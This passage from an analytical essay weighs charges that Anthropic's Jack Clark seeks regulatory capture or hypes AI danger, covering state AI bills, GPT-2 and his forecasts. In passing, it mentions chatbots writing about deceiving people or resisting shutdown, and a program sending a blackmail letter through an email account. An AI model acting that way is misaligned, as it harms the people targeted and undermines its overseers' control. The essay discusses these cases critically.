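| Highest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| New state office to monitor AI | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

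Clark got much of what he wanted. The revenue threshold protects a company that has spent heavily on training but sells little, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents stayed. But many companies and trade groups lobbied for changes, and there is no evidence that Clark's objections in particular persuaded Hochul.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (2025) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the signed act. A safety advocate can see a pattern, since Anthropic also came to view SB 1047 more favorably only after legislators softened it. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company's backing of SB 53 helped create a law that a second state could copy. Both accounts fit the events, but they differ over whether New York would otherwise have had the stronger law or no law at all.

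### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

The accelerationists' version of the complaint came from David Sacks at the White House. On 14 October 2025, he responded to Clark's post of his Berkeley speech by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

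Regulatory capture, or regulation shaped to suit a firm, often works through fixed costs. Suppose obeying a law costs every AI company $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a startup that takes in $10 million, but 0.04% for a company that takes in $5 billion. The large company may gain from such a law because the law drives out competitors.

Sacks made three claims that each need separate evidence: that Anthropic uses fear to get rules passed, that the rules burden startups more than they burden Anthropic, and that Anthropic wants them for this reason.

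Clark acknowledges that he tells people what frightens him in the hope of getting rules. Anyone who believes a product is dangerous would do the same. This would discredit him only if he exaggerated or faked the fear, and several observers who disagree about AI thought his fear was genuine. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called their sincerity obvious. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it.

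Sincerity is only a partial defence, because a person can be honestly afraid and still prefer rules that suit his employer. Liron Shapira, a safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but calls the company hypocritical, because its example makes building AI seem acceptable for anybody.

Mowshowitz, who had called Clark's speech sincere and excellent and urged his readers to read all of it, disputed Sacks's remark about a "state regulatory frenzy." He replied that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the state bills, that it had asked for a weaker SB 1047, and that SB 53 was the only state bill he could remember it endorsing outright. He added that Sacks himself had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a possible model for a national law. Clark's thread on the RAISE Act also counts against Sacks, since a company behind a wave of state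 regulation would be unlikely to have its head of policy criticize one of the leading bills.

### Whether the rules burden startups

SB 53 is the best test of this claim because Anthropic openly supported it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold New York later adopted. Anthropic earns far more than that, and nearly all startups earn far less. A few duties, such as reporting serious incidents, also apply to developers with less revenue, but only if they train models with an enormous amount of computing power. SB 53 has almost no direct cost for a typical startup that builds an app on someone else's model.

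Sacks could make a better case about companies that hope to join the frontier. A new lab whose revenue passes $500 million would have to write and publish a safety framework. Anthropic already had one, so the law required little that it wasn't already doing. That gives Anthropic a real advantage, but only over a few very well-funded companies. The rules could also affect startups indirectly if the labs raised their prices to cover compliance. Because the law mostly requires documents, compliance probably costs little compared with training a model.

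The claim about purpose is harder to settle, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders privately want. SB 53 is evidence against it, because a company that wanted to crush startups would not have endorsed a law that exempts them. Clark's remark about the RAISE Act, though misleading, was also a complaint that the act would hurt smaller companies.

Anthropic could still have a selfish reason to support mild laws, because legislators could pass them instead of strict ones. This is the form of capture that worries safety advocates, and the MisAnthropic Statement's complaint about self-serving rules is broad enough to include it. The record on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act is consistent with both this motive and an honest belief that only modest laws pass.

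### Clark's replies to Sacks

According to The Decoder, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had a slightly different view in some. On X, he told Sacks that Anthropic would love to work with him.

He said he would have preferred a federal standard and that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. He said the federal government "doesn't have a track record of moving particularly quickly on large ...". Anthropic has kept roughly the same position since Sarah Heck took over its public policy. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that in June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

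Clark said that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation. He said the company had over 300,000 business customers, many of them new companies that used its models, and had learned that simple rules would help everyone if they included a threshold to protect startups. This is a good answer for startups that are customers, since Anthropic earns money when they do well, but it has no such interest in a startup that wants to train a rival to Claude.

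Clark also compared transparency rules to "a label on the side of the AI products you use". He said food, medicine and aircraft all have labels, so AI could too. He thinks such rules would help avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he believes held back nuclear power.

The comparison makes SB 53 sound harmless, presumably by design, but two of his three examples support much stronger rules. A drug company must show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft maker must have its design certified before the plane can carry passengers. A safety advocate could use the same examples to ask why a frontier lab should be free to release a model with only a label.

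### Sacks repeats the charge

In August 2026, on the "All In" podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said anything like that. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. This time his target was Amodei, who wrote the reply.

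Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, and others applied only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing power, which open models only partly reduce.

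Sacks answered that any agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said models would wait in line for testing and approval while China's developers carried on. This objection is more serious than his original one because it concerns a kind of regulation that SB 53 doesn't contain. Anthropic can survive a three-month delay in releasing a finished model, but a young company with one product might run out of money. An agency that tested only the most capable models would spare most startups, but the wait would still hurt a new lab trying to catch up with Anthropic.

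## The charge that his warnings are hype

Sacks's other complaint about Clark's Berkeley speech was that it was "fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported, which implies that there is less to fear than Clark says. Ethics critics agree with him on that, although they usually want companies to face more accountability, not less. Someone who calls Clark's warnings hype may be making any of three claims:

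- The warnings are false, because AI cannot do what he fears.
- They are exaggerated, because the danger is smaller or further off than he says.
- They serve Clark and Anthropic, whether or not they are true.

Critics often treat evidence that the warnings are profitable as evidence that they are false. But an umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be right, even though his financial interest makes his forecast weaker evidence of rain.

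An invented example shows how much a financial motive could weaken Clark's warnings as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as Clark says. She also thinks that someone in his job would warn of the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Hearing his warning should raise her estimate to 25%. If she decides that money would make him give the warning 90% of the time in either case, her estimate should stay at 10%. She would need evidence about AI, rather than about his motive, to go below 10%.

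### Clark's stake in Anthropic

Clark has a very large financial stake in Anthropic. Citing the company's share filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Clark held 242,271,840 shares, including some options, at the end of September 2026. This was about 1.4% of the company, worth $14.3 billion at the price private investors had paid that spring. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of public trading, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At that price, Clark's holding was worth about $23.5 billion. Lichtenberg reports that the co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

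Clark also shares control of Anthropic. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said that a company belonging to him and the other six co-founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

Some people give the same warnings without owning shares in Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company and warned that AI could end humanity, gave up his stock when he left. Fortune (2026) praised him for it but complained that he offered few details. His case shows that an insider can be frightened without profiting from it, but it isn't evidence of what Clark would say if he owned no shares.

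### GPT-2

People were accusing Clark of hype before Anthropic existed. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given two sentences about the theft of a train carriage full of nuclear material, GPT-2 produced a news report with an invented quotation from the energy secretary. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in an email to selected journalists and in a blog post that the lab would release only a much smaller version. He said OpenAI feared that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The Next Web quoted him calling the decision an experiment and saying that OpenAI was not sure it was right.

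One newspaper told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, and others called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt and fear-mongering. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued with Clark on Twitter and accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. She also said that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild it from published research.

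Clark replied that people might use the technology to impersonate others or fabricate news. In another tweet, he said part of the idea was "to have this conversation" and asked who should assess a risk that only testing can reveal, and how.

Outside researchers could have helped to answer that, but OpenAI had given the full model to a few journalists instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained about this and said OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers with no rigorous assessment. EFF objected that nobody outside the company could check the dangers, but it did not say they were imaginary.

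In a blog post that Zeus News carries, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote that both sides had a point. He took the risk seriously and had himself trained a program in 2015 to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he thought that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance that any of dozens of labs might have made within a month or two, and that withholding it therefore achieved little. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had admitted others could copy the work and hoped only to gain time. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was a bad way to start a serious discussion.

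OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2024, when anyone could train a comparable model for about $20, Clark reconsidered the episode in an essay. Willison (2024) quotes the main passages in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark wrote that forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that he and his colleagues had been bad at predicting the timing, scale and severity. He called this "a big problem" when people use imagined risks to justify policy in the present. He also warned that governments seldom give back powers, though he still wanted them to monitor AI's abilities and effects.

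Clark in effect conceded that he had exaggerated, at least about timing and severity, but not that the fear was baseless or that the announcement was a stunt. His advice about government power is also hard to reconcile with his call in Bangkok for "unusual and serious rules". He could answer that by 2026 he was relying on test results rather than imagination, but critics may fairly hold him to his own warning.

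### The ethics critics' argument

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the danger itself. In a social media thread in November 2023, she called language models "synthetic text extruding machines". In her view, they produce plausible wording, and readers supply the meaning. She called the idea that such software is about to become conscious and attack humanity "unscientific nonsense". She said that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype" because software that could take over the world sounds amazing, which helps to sell it.

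Bender put the burden of proof on those making the extraordinary claims. She wanted reporters to ask whose data and labour companies exploit, who has no recourse when an automated system decides against them, and what AI does to the environment. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she repeated the argument to the BBC that year, saying that companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and exploited workers.

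The complaint about distraction is only partly true of Clark. In his Berkeley speech, he urged the public to demand data from the labs on jobs and children's mental health. Bender has a stronger case on the environment, since Clark has urged Congress to expand America's power supply for AI.

Her argument is about the industry. Ethics critics have written little about Clark by name, or about the "creature" he described in Berkeley, but they have mocked his colleagues for similar language. In *Anthropic Imagines a Very Special Boy* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 recorded before a live audience, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read out an interview with Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who wrote most of the document describing the character Claude should have. Staff nicknamed the document the "soul doc", and the audience shouted "Ridicule as praxis!"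 whenever the word "soul" came up. Hanna mentioned Clark in passing, as a joke.

Bender also said that when a chatbot produces text about deceiving people or not wanting its makers to shut it down, it is drawing on science fiction in its training data. She thinks Askell mistakes "papier-mâché" made of text for a self. Her explanation could apply to Clark's comparison of Claude to a hammer that says it is a hammer. People have written many stories about machines that discover what they are, and a program that imitates human writing will sometimes produce similar ones.

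This is a good objection to the idea that Claude has an inner life, but a weaker one to Clark's fear, which is about behaviour. A blackmail letter sent by a program with access to an email account can harm the victim even if the program wrote it because its training data included thrillers.

The creature image does have a drawback, because people may not blame anyone for a wild animal the way they blame a manufacturer for a faulty product. Clark himself has used a comparison that avoids this by making clear who built the product. In April 2025, commenting on a Google DeepMind paper, he asked readers to imagine Ford publishing research on the "Car as an adversary" and admitting that its cars might decide to run over crowds. Willison reproduced the passage.

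The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related complaint about Anthropic's research into whether its models could have welfare. In *New adventures in AI hype*, he suspects that the company is really telling customers its product is "so smart we need to give it rights". He does not name Clark, and Clark's own remarks on the subject do not fit the complaint well. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Clark told the economist Tyler Cowen that experimenting on potatoes differs from experimenting on monkeys, and that "we're still in the potato regime". He expected AI to move past that stage eventually, and worried that people would stand by while a great crime took place.

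Later results have weakened one part of Bender's case. Her thread was about a report that an OpenAI system could do school mathematics, and she replied that a calculator does it more reliably. Three years later the best AI could solve nearly all of FrontierMath, whose problems are beyond any calculator. Calling the software a text machine may be accurate, but it was a poor guide to what the software would be able to do. Her demand for evidence still applies to the further claim that such systems could escape human control.

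### "Doom marketing"

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but still call the warnings advertising. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described the charge as "doom marketing", in which Anthropic hypes its products as so good that they are bad. Doom marketing is supposed to impress customers and investors, whereas Sacks thinks the company frightens legislators to get rules it likes.

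The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, published in May 2026, opens with Clark, who had told Axios that full recursive self-improvement was more likely than not by the end of 2028. The essay argues that calling AI the most consequential technology in history both cautions the public and excites investors, and that calling oneself the responsible developer is both a moral claim and a commercial advantage. It notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers. But it also says that "we are sprinting toward a cliff", so its complaint is that the warnings are profitable, not that they are false.

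The timing of the fundraising is weak evidence even of that, because Anthropic's revenue growth could have attracted investors without an essay about catastrophe. Thompson noted that the company's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026.

The October share filing is more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, it would probably have emphasised the danger there. But Mowshowitz also found that the core of the business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Clark cites the same prospect as a reason to build a way to slow AI development. This supports the critics' suspicion that Anthropic uses one prediction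 both to warn about AI and to attract investors, but it also suggests that Anthropic believes the prediction.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he criticized the June 2026 post by Clark and Favaro. In an extract in TagTeam's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, he points out that the post only seems to propose a pause, because Anthropic would continue as long as the least cautious developers did. Newport read the post correctly, but an offer to pause can be sincere even if it depends on what other developers do.

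Thompson raised the marketing question with Clark in March 2026, quoting the economics writer Noah Smith's summary of the industry's pitch: "our product will make you economically useless, and possibly kill you!" Thompson added that Henry Ford could truthfully have said that cars would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans every decade, but carmakers did not talk like that.

Clark replied that technology companies had once promised only good and had lost people's trust when social media also did harm. He said "it would be negligent of us" not to say how AI could go wrong. He pointed out that scientists in biology and early nanotechnology had also discussed benefits and risks together, and admitted that the AI industry spends too little time on the benefits.

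If the warnings are meant to make the public like AI, they are not working. Thompson cited an NBC News poll in which AI's net favourability was minus 20, lower than any politician's in the survey. Amodei denied in August 2026 that warnings were the main cause of this unpopularity. He blamed a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026). AI's unpopularity does not refute the charge of doom marketing, however, because businesses may buy a product that voters dislike.

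Clark's answer about negligence holds only if his judgement about AI is sound and the warnings are accurate, because a company has a duty to disclose only real hazards.

### How his forecasts have held up

Most of Clark's checkable forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. They are a fair test of whether he exaggerates its power, but they provide little evidence about whether he is right about catastrophe. GPT-2 is the clearest case of him warning about a specific harm and later judging his own warning.

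In early 2025 Clark told Politico that by late 2026 or early 2027 there would be AI systems that could match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, work through complex tasks alone for long periods, and operate drones or robots. Willison commented that he tends to ignore statements with "this much future-facing hype", especially from labs that are raising money and trying to influence American policy. But he added that Clark's excellent newsletter made him take Clark more seriously than many other sources.

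The forecast has been more accurate than the word "hype" suggests. In the physics test that Clark described in Bangkok, an OpenAI model got all but one of the problems right. The part about robots looks less well supported, since in the same lecture Clark was still urging governments to build robotics capacity.

Clark's claim in October 2025 that AI was improving "bits of the next AI" has also held up. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing most of the code behind Claude by June 2026, though the amount of code is a crude measure of research. In November 2026 an outside group found that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year. Clark had claimed only partial help, and these reports describe more. Full self-improvement was still a plan that Anthropic was presenting to investors in October 2026, and Clark's dates for it have not yet arrived.

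He has been cautious about economic growth. When Cowen asked him in March 2025 how fast the American economy would be growing in ten years, Clark said between 3% and 5%, at a time when others in the field were talking of 20% or 30%. He reasoned that AI would produce very fast growth in a small part of the economy, while large sectors such as healthcare adopted it slowly. In an invented example, if a twentieth of the economy grows by 30% a year and the rest by 2%, the whole grows by 3.4%.

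He also doubted that AI would move easily into the physical world. Self-driving cars had shown promise early and then taken years of hard work, and in a recent paper on robot hands the best success rate was 60%. He said he would not buy a robot butler that dropped his baby 40% of the time. Nobody can check the forecast until 2035, but it is a strange one for someone trying to hype AI. Clark told Cowen that he had "consistently underestimated AI progress" and might be doing so again.

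Clark has even disagreed with his own chief executive's most alarming economic forecast. Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%, perhaps within five years. When Thompson asked whether he agreed, Clark said no, because the outcome is "a choice that we can make". He added that big changes in employment take a long time to work through an economy. If AI destroyed jobs in one sector while creating wealth in another, he said, governments could pay for more teachers and nurses and subsidize their wages.

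In his answer, Clark predicts that the change will be slow and hopes that governments will respond well. Only the prediction can later count for or against him. But his answer is some evidence against the charge of hype, because someone who wanted to frighten the public could have agreed with Amodei.
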